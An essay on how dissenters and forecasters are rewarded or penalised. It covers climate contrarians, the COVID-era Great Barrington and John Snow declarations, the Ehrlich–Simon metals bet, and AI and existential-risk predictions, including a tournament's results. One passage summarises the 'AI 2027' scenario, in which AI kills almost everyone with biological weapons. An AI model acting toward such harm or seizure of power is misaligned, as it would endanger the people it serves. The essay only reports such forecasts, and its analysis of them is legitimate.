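Judith Curry, the climatologist who objected to the published list of climate contrarians, used to head the School of Earth and Atmospheric Sciences at Georgia Tech. For most of her career she was known for research on hurricanes and Arctic ice. Around 2010 she began debating climate science on skeptical blogs, which annoyed and even infuriated many colleagues, according to Scientific American's *Climate Heretic*. She gave up her tenured post on January 1, 2017.

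Curry (2017) wrote that climate scientists get funding, publications, good jobs and committee seats only if their work goes in directions approved by "a politicized academic establishment". She said young skeptics often have to choose between scientific integrity and "career suicide".

Curry's own losses are harder to identify. Georgia Tech didn't dismiss her. She had published 186 articles, qualified for a pension and asked for the title of emeritus professor. She had also grown bored with academic journals, since a paper might reach 100 readers and her blog reached many more. The worst penalties she described fell on younger scientists, none of whom she named.

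She already had another job to go to. In 2006 she and a colleague had founded a forecasting company, which by 2017 employed seven other scientists with doctorates. Most of its revenue came from forecasts of the weather days to months ahead, so its customers were mainly paying for those rather than for doubt about climate change. The company let her earn a living while dissenting, but it didn't reward the dissent. Her invitation to testify before a congressional committee in March 2017 is a better example of a reward.

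Judith Curry's critics deny that she suffered professionally just for dissenting. DeSmog's *Judith Curry*, a profile on a site she considers partisan, cites scientists who accuse her of elementary mistakes and unsupported claims. If they are right, she lost their respect by making bad arguments. Both explanations could be partly true. To separate them, someone would have to check whether climatologists criticize bad arguments for the mainstream view just as harshly.

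### Roger Pielke Jr.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, accepts that humans are warming the planet, as Legal Insurrection's *The challenges of being a “Climate Change Heretic”* points out, but he disputes many claims about extreme weather. In *How To Get Rid of a Tenured Professor*, Pielke says he told Congress that the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, had found increases in heat waves and extreme rainfall but very little evidence that hurricanes, floods and droughts had gotten worse. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, publicly disputed what Pielke said about drought, and DeSmog's *Roger Pielke Jr* lists other critics.

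A 2014 email provides evidence of one of the penalties Pielke describes. In it, an editor at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told a billionaire donor that Pielke would still be writing about climate for the news site FiveThirtyEight if it weren't for the think tank's climate blog. The Washington Examiner's *Roger Pielke, Jr. On His Life as a ‘Climate Heretic’* reproduces the passage. The editor was trying to impress a donor and may have exaggerated, but the email shows that someone considered silencing Pielke an achievement.

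In 2015 Representative Raúl Grijalva asked the University of Colorado Boulder to investigate whether Exxon had secretly paid Pielke for his testimony. The university cleared him. In *The Hounding of Roger Pielke Jr*, Pielke says the affair changed his career anyway, and that for five years nobody on or off campus asked him how he was doing. He left at the end of 2024, after almost 24 years. His departure was officially voluntary, though he says he felt pushed out. He accuses his department chair of an apparent vendetta, but in a passage quoted in The College Fix's *Professor says UC Boulder pushed him out for divergent climate change views* he admits he can't be sure what motivated it.

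Pielke seems happy with what he gained by leaving academia. In *Why I am Leaving Academia*, he writes that his new post at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gives his work a path to "much greater impact and influence".

Pielke also kept more standing among academics than the word "heretic" suggests. His *About Roger Pielke Jr* lists an honorary professorship at University College London in 2022 and election to the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters in 2024, both long after the investigation. Jonathan Gilligan, an environmental scientist at Vanderbilt who disagrees with Pielke about many things, wrote that he taught one of Pielke's books every year (*Science Police*, 2017). Even Boulder lists Pielke as a professor emeritus and as a speaker at a 2026 conference (University of Colorado Boulder's *Roger Pielke Jr*). His worst losses were apparently local. But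 he had tenure throughout, and a lecturer on a one-year contract might not have lasted long enough to receive these honors.

### The Department of Energy's five authors

The US government has since given climate dissenters official roles. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five people to write a report on how greenhouse gases affect the American climate: Curry, the climatologists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. His department also hired Koonin, Christy and Spencer, according to The Daily Climate's *New hires in Department of Energy challenge climate science consensus*.

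Wright wrote in his foreword, which Curry (2025) reproduced, that media coverage leaves many people with an exaggerated or incomplete view of climate change. He picked the authors shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main climate report (Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026)). So dissenters gained government positions in the same few months that mainstream scientists lost theirs.

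The DoE report came out in July 2025 and mainly questioned how severe the warming would be. The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organized a 450-page review by other scientists. Dessler (2026), in *The Fix is Still In*, says the reviewers found that the report quoted selectively, left out contrary results and made simple errors, and he calls it "fossil-fuel propaganda". McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, replies that the report quotes extensively from the IPCC and relies on mainstream research, and that its authors demanded and received complete editorial independence.

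Those replies don't fully answer the criticism. The simulated propagandist who forwarded only unfavorable studies also relied on honest research, and independent authors can choose their evidence selectively without anyone telling them to. McKitrick has a stronger point when he says that the group published its draft for public comment. Curry (2025) reports in *DOE Climate Assessment Report* that more than 2,300 comments had arrived by September 2, although she considered most of those she read non-substantive.

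Two environmental groups sued under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and balance their members' viewpoints. The department disbanded the working group on September 3, which Gavin (2025), in *DOE CWG Report "Moot"?*, described as an attempt to end the lawsuit. The lawsuit continued, and two weeks later Judge William Young ruled that the law applied, though he refused to issue a preliminary injunction (Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025)). On January 30, 2026, he ruled that the department had acted unlawfully, as Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reported. The ruling concerned how the department had formed and run the working group, not whether its members were right about the climate.

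The court also ordered the release of the group's emails. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists who opposed the report, noted that the emails show Spencer's disdain for the arguments of a fellow dissenter, the physicist and prominent contrarian Will Happer.

The head of the Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when he proposed repealing the endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health, as the *New York Times* reporter Lisa Friedman wrote. The final repeal rested on the argument that the agency had no legal power to regulate these gases, so the report's effect is easy to overstate. According to Eos' *A Climate Skeptic Will Oversee the National Climate Assessment*, the report served to justify the repeal, while McKitrick says that the agency denied relying on it in a footnote to the final version. The two accounts probably refer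 to different stages.

The group may do more government work, since Eos reports that in December 2025 the administration invited it to start again on the National Climate Assessment. Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist who has called climate change an "imaginary problem", now heads the program responsible for the assessment. Of the climate dissenters described here, he has gone furthest in dismissing the danger, and he received the most senior post. The assessment may not have gotten far, because S&P Global (2026) reported in July that work on it was still halted.

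McKitrick said in February that the court's conditions prevented the five from revising their report or answering comments as a group. On November 12, Dessler wrote that one of the five had told him a revised version existed. He thinks scientists will regard the revision as a sham unless an independent editor checks the authors' replies to their critics, as happens at journals and the IPCC.

### Two declarations about COVID-19

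In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, two groups of scientists published rival proposals for handling the pandemic. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford wrote one of them, the Great Barrington Declaration. It opposed general lockdowns and recommended "focused protection", which meant shielding old and vulnerable people while everyone else lived fairly normally. The three scientists believed the population would inevitably reach herd immunity, the point at which too few people can still catch a virus for it to keep spreading widely.

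The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet* on October 14, expressed doubt that anyone could shield the vulnerable while the virus spread freely, and called it unethical to pursue herd immunity through infection. It urged governments to control the spread until vaccines and treatments arrived, according to Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*

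The Great Barrington Declaration mostly expressed doubt about lockdowns. Someone could sign it and still believe the virus was extremely dangerous to the old, so signing didn't by itself make anyone a contrarian skeptic. Bhattacharya went further in March 2020, when he and a colleague suggested in *The Wall Street Journal* that the virus might be far less deadly than people feared.

Critics often called the Great Barrington Declaration a fringe view. Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues (2022), in *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy*, quote an email in which Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, referred to "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating published takedown" of their premises.

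### Citations and Twitter followers

In *Citation impact and social media visibility* (2022), Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis tested whether the Great Barrington Declaration was fringe by comparing its 47 original signatories with the 34 of the John Snow Memorandum. He called scientists "top-cited" if a combined measure of their citations put them in the top 2 percent of their field or the top 100,000 in all of science, either over their careers or in 2019 alone.

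| April 2021 | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Top-cited | 21 (45 percent) | 15 (44 percent) |
| Had a personal Twitter account | 19 | 34 |
| Median number of followers | 0 | 31,600 |
| Had more than 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was clearly not a fringe document, and that its opponents' strong presence on Twitter may have made their view look dominant.

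The first part is right if "fringe" means that no distinguished scientist agrees. But the numbers don't measure how common each opinion was, as the tongue-in-cheek blog post *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022) objected. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 eminent experts favor strict measures and 100 oppose them. If each side recruits 20 for its list, the two lists will look equally distinguished even though one opinion is nine times as common. Finding out what experts thought would have required surveying a random sample.

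Eminence in any field also gave scientists credibility in the debate. Among the top-cited signatories of the John Snow Memorandum, 9 of 15 had epidemiology, public health or virology as their main or second field, compared with 4 of 21 for the Great Barrington Declaration, whose others included a philosopher and a climate researcher. This classification is crude. Lockdowns also affect much besides infection, so a wider range of experts was not necessarily a weakness.

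The study's use of the "Kardashian index" drew the most ridicule. The index compares a scientist's number of Twitter followers with the number one would expect from *C*, the scientist's total citations:

K = followers / (43.3 × *C*^0.32)

A geneticist proposed the Kardashian index in 2014 and called anyone with a score above 5 a "Science Kardashian". Orac (2022), in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian*, pointed out that the index was satire, which Ioannidis and his reviewers had apparently missed.

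Ioannidis also seems to have miscalculated the index. The formula uses a scientist's total citations as *C*, but his published scores fit only if *C* is the h-index, which is much smaller. (An h-index of 30 means that 30 of a scientist's papers have at least 30 citations each.) Karol Sikora, a cancer specialist who signed the Great Barrington Declaration, had 330,300 followers and 4,401 citations, so his score should be about 520, but the published score is 2,569. For the 13 scientists with more than 50,000 followers, the correct scores run from about 64 to 521 instead of 363 to 2,569. The main comparison is unaffected because it uses follower counts, not the index.

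Ioannidis reported that he had signed neither document and had friends who had signed each. He distrusts petitions, and his *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020) had argued, days before the declaration appeared, that signatures shouldn't decide scientific truth. But he had publicly questioned the evidence for drastic measures in March 2020, and soon afterward he and Bhattacharya co-wrote, with others, a disputed study that suggested the virus was less deadly than it seemed. In 2024 he accused *The BMJ*, a leading medical journal, of bias toward advocates of aggressive measures. The surgeon David Gorski replied in Respectful Insolence's *John Ioannidis attacks The BMJ as biased about COVID-19 in a preprint* (2024) that the journal was, if anything, too open to contrarians. Ioannidis's involvement is a reason to check his numbers, which anyone can do because he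 published them.

Dissent could also attract an audience quickly. According to Shir-Raz and colleagues, Twitter restricted one of Kulldorff's posts about vaccines in March 2021 so that people couldn't like or share it. From April to November that year, his following grew from 58,800 to 171,300. Bhattacharya, who had no account in April, had 80,800 followers by November. Over the same months, the median for the John Snow signatories rose only from 31,600 to 34,600, but comparing two leaders with a median exaggerates the difference. Rochelle Walensky, a John Snow signatory who had become director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), went from 90,000 to 345,800.

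### Thirteen dissenters and a survey of threats

Less famous dissenters describe heavier losses. Shir-Raz and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and scientists from seven countries who had challenged official positions on COVID-19. Interviewees reported losing jobs, editorships and committee seats. Some said medical boards had investigated their licenses. One said a former employer had sued him for more than a million dollars, and another said he had left his name off a paper to protect the paper.

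The interviewees also described gains. Some had built followings online, and others had made new friends or founded organizations to treat patients and publish research. One spoke of a "new thing in life". The researchers didn't ask for enough financial detail to show whether any of this replaced a lost salary, and they say many interviewees suffered heavy professional and financial losses.

The study shows what suppression felt like to these 13 people, but not how common suppression was, because the researchers looked for known critics of pandemic policy and then asked them to suggest others. All 13 had fought back, and the researchers acknowledge that their method would miss anyone who fell silent as soon as they met opposition. The interviews were anonymous, so nobody can ask the employers for their side. Some of the disputes concerned advice about vaccines and treatments, and a hospital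 might have had good reason to worry about a doctor who gave patients bad advice.

People who defended the mainstream view suffered as well. In October 2021 the journal *Nature* published a survey of 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. About 22 percent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15 percent death threats. Scientists who had been threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true rates could be lower. The survey wasn't designed to compare dissenters with their opponents, but many respondents came from lists of experts that science press offices recommend to reporters, which would have included few dissenters. Visible scientists on either side apparently risked threats from strangers. Losing a job or an editorship seems more specific to dissent, although no comparable study has measured such losses among mainstream scientists.

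### From lockdown critic to NIH director

Bhattacharya kept his professorship at Stanford throughout the pandemic. In November 2024, Donald Trump nominated him to run the NIH, the world's largest public funder of medical research, where an earlier director had wanted a takedown of his ideas. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 53 votes to 47.

By July 2026 he was also acting director of the CDC, and he accused Anthony Fauci, the best-known defender of official pandemic policy, of abusing power (CBS News, *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"* (2026)). He was still running the NIH on November 16, when he named a permanent director of the infectious-disease institute that Fauci used to lead, which has a $6.56 billion budget (Newsroom America, *NIH Names Dr. John H. Powers III Permanent Director of NIAID* (2026)).

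Politicians rewarded a dissenter with the job of NIH director. This did more than make up for the dissenter's lost standing, because the director influences which researchers get grants, and so has power over other people's standing in the field.

Bhattacharya seems to have needed both his dissent and political alignment with Trump to be nominated. He was a health economist who had never run a large agency, and few politicians would have heard of him without the declaration. But he had published it more than four years before the nomination, and it brought him no federal post while Joe Biden was president. Because he expressed the opinion long before he got the office, this looks like selection by reward. Keeping the job may not require complete obedience. In September 2026, he refused Trump's instruction to cut Harvard's research grants, according to a Politico report cited in The Harvard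 Crimson's *NIH Director Bhattacharya Refuses Trump Demand to Cut Harvard Funding, Politico Reports* (2026).

The other signatories' careers also suggest that party mattered. At least three of the 47 original Great Barrington signatories later received federal health posts, all under Trump. They were Bhattacharya, Kulldorff and the pediatrician Cody Meissner, whom the health secretary put on a vaccine advisory committee in 2025. At least three of the 34 John Snow signatories also received such posts, all under Biden. Walensky ran the CDC, Marc Lipsitch helped lead its forecasting center and Nahid Bhadelia advised the White House. The shares are 6 percent and 9 percent, but the numbers are too small for the difference to mean anything.

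About 44 of the 47 original dissenters apparently got no federal health post, although many live in other countries and could hardly have expected one. Kulldorff's case is mixed, since he has said he lost his position at Harvard after refusing a COVID-19 vaccine. In climate, the five authors and Wielicki are also few compared with the 386 contrarians whose press coverage researchers counted.

Treating office as a lottery shows how poor a bargain it would be for most people. If dissent costs a scientist *L* for certain and brings office with probability *p*, the office makes up for the loss on average only if it is worth more than

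*L* / *p*

For an original Great Barrington signatory, *p* was about 3 in 47, so the office would have to be worth nearly 16 times the loss. By November 2021 the declaration had about 15,000 signatures from medical and public health scientists, according to its website. For one of those signatories chosen at random, the office would have to be worth about 5,000 times the loss, though most of them probably lost little or nothing by signing. The lottery is worst for someone like Shir-Raz's interviewees, who lost a job over their dissent but weren't famous enough for a president to notice.

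## What being wrong costs each side

In principle, people who wrongly dismiss or wrongly predict a catastrophe should lose some of the audience, income or standing they gained by doing so. But catastrophes are rare, so a skeptic can be wrong for decades before anyone notices, and someone whose warning works can look foolish because the catastrophe never happened.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose a skeptic thinks a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and an alarmist thinks the chance is 5 percent. The probability of ten years without a disaster is

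- 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, if the skeptic is right;
- 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, if the alarmist is right.

Ten quiet years therefore favor the skeptic's figure by only about 1.5 to 1, so a listener who started at even odds should become about 60 percent confident in it. But the public sees ten correct calls in a row from the skeptic and ten false warnings from the alarmist.

Suppose a skeptic puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 percent and an alarmist puts it at 5 percent. It would take about 73 years without a disaster to favor the skeptic's figure by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favor the alarmist's figure by 5 to 1, which cancels out about 39 quiet years. Most careers are too short to provide that much evidence. Someone who calls a real yearly risk of 1 percent imaginary has about a two-in-three chance of finishing a forty-year career without a disaster.

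Yearly scorecards have the same weakness. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, acknowledges that forecasting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". It prefers to predict unusual events. By July 2026, it had gotten 31 of 59 predictions right and another 8 partly right.

Nobody could pay out a bet on human extinction after it happened, so when Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made one in 2017, Caplan paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. This arrangement works for money but not for reputation, because the public can hardly apologize to an alarmist before the disaster happens.

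### Warnings that people heed

An alarmist can also look wrong because people acted on the warnings. Suppose someone correctly warns that each of ten hazards has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts. If governments take precautions that prevent nine out of ten of these disasters, the expected number of disasters falls from 5 to 0.5. The warnings were accurate, but on average only 5 percent of them will seem to have come true. Because of the precautions, a skeptic who opposed them all will seem right about 95 percent of the hazards, on average, instead of 50 percent.

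Many people feared that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, so programmers spent years repairing old software. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim that the warning prevented it. One way to check this claim is to look at places that ignored the warning. This works fairly well for floods and epidemics, because some governments act and others don't. It wouldn't work for extinction from AI, since one careless developer might kill everyone, including people in countries that took precautions. But if nobody took the precautions and nothing happened, the claim is false.

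### A bet on five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would soon outrun the supply of food and other resources. In 1971 he said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered to take that bet. He also offered a more realistic bet that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let Ehrlich choose the materials.

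In their bet with Julian Simon, Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each on September 29, 1980. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

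The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990, Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07 because the metals had lost about 58 percent of their value.

Simon's win was partly luck. In *Luck or Skill?* (2009), Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of the 98 periods, with an average return of 10.5 percent. The real bet covered one of his 15 worst periods. They point out that recessions, cartels and speculation also move metal prices, so one decade's prices are weak evidence about scarcity.

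But their figures don't show that Ehrlich was the better forecaster. The 98 periods overlap heavily and contain only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin tossed ten times will come up heads at least six times in 38 percent of trials. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades, as well as a single bet over the whole century. *Better lucky than good* (2022) considers what the two men could have known in 1980 and concludes that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully chosen portfolio.

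Ehrlich's predictions about famine are a better test of his warnings than the price of tin, and they were badly wrong. He wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980". India's food production rose sharply, and over the following decades its people ate considerably more on average while the population doubled.

Simon had failures too. In 1996 he bet $1,000 that timber would get cheaper, and he conceded the next year. He also refused a second bet, offered by Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, on 15 trends that included global temperature and the area of tropical forest. He said it was like being asked to bet on the condition of a running track when his prediction was about the runners. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends.

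Ehrlich received most of the scientific honors. He won the Crafoord Prize in 1990, the year he lost the bet, followed by a Heinz Award in 1995 and the Tyler Prize for Environmental Achievement in 1998. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2012. Simon kept his professorship at the University of Maryland until his death in 1998, but he doesn't seem to have won any comparable scientific prize. This is weaker evidence that science rewards false alarms than it appears, because the Crafoord Prize recognized Ehrlich's research on fragmented animal populations, which was good regardless of whether his prediction of famine in India came true.

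Outside biology, Ehrlich's reputation did suffer. Kiel and colleagues report that the bet appears in most textbooks on environmental economics, and that opponents of environmental regulation often bring it up. But he kept issuing warnings. He published *The Population Explosion* in 1990, and in 2015 he said of his 1968 book that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today".

### Ed Zitron's missed predictions

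Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm, is skeptical of AI's usefulness but alarmist about its finances. Years without a crash therefore count against his warnings, just as years without the predicted famines counted against Ehrlich's.

The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, audited his forecasts in 2026. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without favoring right or wrong ones, and then read the posts it linked to. Luu discarded predictions that nobody could disprove or that were bound to come true, scored only those with known outcomes, and judged Zitron "wrong on roughly everything". The misses include these:

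- In November 2024, Zitron called Meta a dying company. Its revenue rose 22 percent that year and another 22 percent the next.
- He wrote that Google's chief executive should be fired for forecasting 500 million users of its Gemini AI by the end of the year. Gemini reached 750 million.
- He expected Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, to sell at a fire-sale price, and thought even $10 billion implausible. It sold for $60 billion.
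- He said the AI bubble would pop no later than the second quarter of 2026.

Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, reproduces the last two from Luu's list.

Luu doesn't calculate an overall score for Zitron but argues that any standard scoring method would give a very poor one, because Zitron sounds so certain. On the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Someone who is always certain scores 0 for each hit and 1 for each miss, so they must be right more than 75 percent of the time to do better. Luu treats some of Zitron's wording as a claim of at least 99.9999 percent confidence. This is a bit harsh, since saying that someone should be fired is an insult, not a probability estimate, but Zitron would do badly even at 90 percent.

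Discarding predictions can bias an audit. Luu left out a forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI did raise the money. Excluding it seems fair, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options. Luu reports owning index funds and some start-up investments but not working at an AI lab. Luu also warns that the audit almost certainly contains errors and is openly contemptuous of Zitron, but the main outcomes are easy to check.

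In *The Reverent in the Right*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) objects more generally to judging critics as forecasters. He thinks that good critiques are diagnoses, and that people who ignore a diagnosis may help bring about what it describes. This is a reasonable defense of someone who criticizes how much power AI companies have, but it doesn't apply when a critic chooses to make a prediction, as Zitron did about the price of Cursor.

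Zitron doesn't seem to have lost his platform over the errors. Nick Heer complains in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that *Vanity Fair* gave him a soft interview and asked only one question about wrong predictions. Zitron answered that he had learned a lot since 2024. He also told *WIRED* that his attacks on the AI industry hadn't lost his firm any business. But the count of 80,000 newsletter subscribers dates from 2025, before some of the predictions failed, so it can't show whether readers left afterward.

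Zitron's misses may have changed how he makes predictions. After predicting when the bubble would pop, he wrote that attaching dates wasn't very useful, and Luu found relatively few dated forecasts from him after that. Skeptics and alarmists are both much harder to embarrass once they stop giving dates.

Few readers check whether predictions came true. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts extremely rapid progress, often cite an accuracy rate of 86 percent for him, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7 percent.

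### Pinker, Alexander and Amodei

When Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a debate in September 2026, Pinker replied that such contests are a spectator sport. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) called most doomsday scenarios preposterous but praised Alexander's integrity. Pinker also suggested that any bet between them be on "verifiable predictions" rather than on which of them an audience found more persuasive.

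In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) listed Pinker's statements going back to 2019, when GPT-2 was new, and accused him of repeatedly doubting that AI would get much smarter. In 2022 the two disagreed about why language models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander expected larger models to get these right, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered them easily, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the flow of fluids.

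In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." It has since improved roughly exponentially by the most widely used measure, the length of the tasks it can complete.

These were mistakes about what AI would be able to do, and Pinker could still be right that it won't exterminate anyone. But they weaken one of his arguments, that doomsday scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others. AI has become better at a very wide range of problems at once, which Alexander's view predicted and Pinker's didn't.

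Pinker replied in November by examining *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander had coauthored and published in April 2025. In one of its endings, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker noted that the authors had considered 2027, then about six weeks away, the single most likely year for such powerful AI to arrive, though their median estimates were later. He also cited Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker describing such odds as "moods with decimal points".

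*AI 2027* hasn't failed yet, so a forecast by Dario Amodei is a better comparison for a prediction about GPT-4. Amodei, who is at least as prominent in the AI debate as Pinker, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) graded this a failure, along with Elon Musk's prediction of human-level AI by the end of 2025.

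Amodei was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Zitron's fans also say that he is "just early". That defense is good only once the event has happened, and even then the predicted date was still wrong.

Amodei's forecast was about progress, not harm, but people have also predicted harms that apparently did not occur by the dates given. *2025 in AI predictions* records one prediction that an AI incident in 2025 would kill hundreds of people or do billions of dollars in damage, and rates it "likely false".

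Neither Pinker nor Amodei seems to have suffered much for his mistakes. The news page on Pinker's website lists an article in *The Boston Globe* from September 2026 and a research paper from July. In *From celebrity intellectual to anti-woke outlaw* (2026), Virginia Heffernan claims that Pinker has lost his way, but her complaints are mainly about his associations, admirers and former field of research. Amodei's company grew to be worth nearly $1 trillion, and rival labs backed his call for a slowdown. Both men were famous for other reasons, so a wrong forecast was a small part of their reputations. A similar mistake might have done more harm to a lesser-known forecaster.

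### A tournament on extinction

Famous people are a poor sample here too. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided this problem by recording forecasts before anyone knew who would be right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022. About half the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

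*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and finally discussed them in mixed groups. The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

According to Longterm Wiki, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. In the institute's follow-up study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 percent and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent.

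Years without a catastrophe will never settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts in the main tournament. Even if humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will favor the superforecasters' figure by only 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

Near-term questions can at least show who forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of 172 questions, the first whose outcomes became known. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

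| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
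| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The experts, who were the more worried group, may have done better on AI simply because they expected more change in general. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they did worse. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

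Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rule's success partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. A skeptic who predicts no catastrophe in each of ten quiet years is right ten times for the same reason.

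Participants' accuracy also barely correlated with their estimates of extinction risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. A weak relationship could still exist, because 38 questions are too few to measure a person's skill precisely, and many weren't about AI. But on this evidence, a listener can't use short-term track records to decide whom to believe about extinction.

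The published results compare groups, so no individual's public reputation was at stake. A participant who made a bad forecast might miss out on a prize but had little reason to fear losing an audience or a job.

The next set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities in every area) exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he says so and the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, although in the second case journalists might well report that the skeptics were right.
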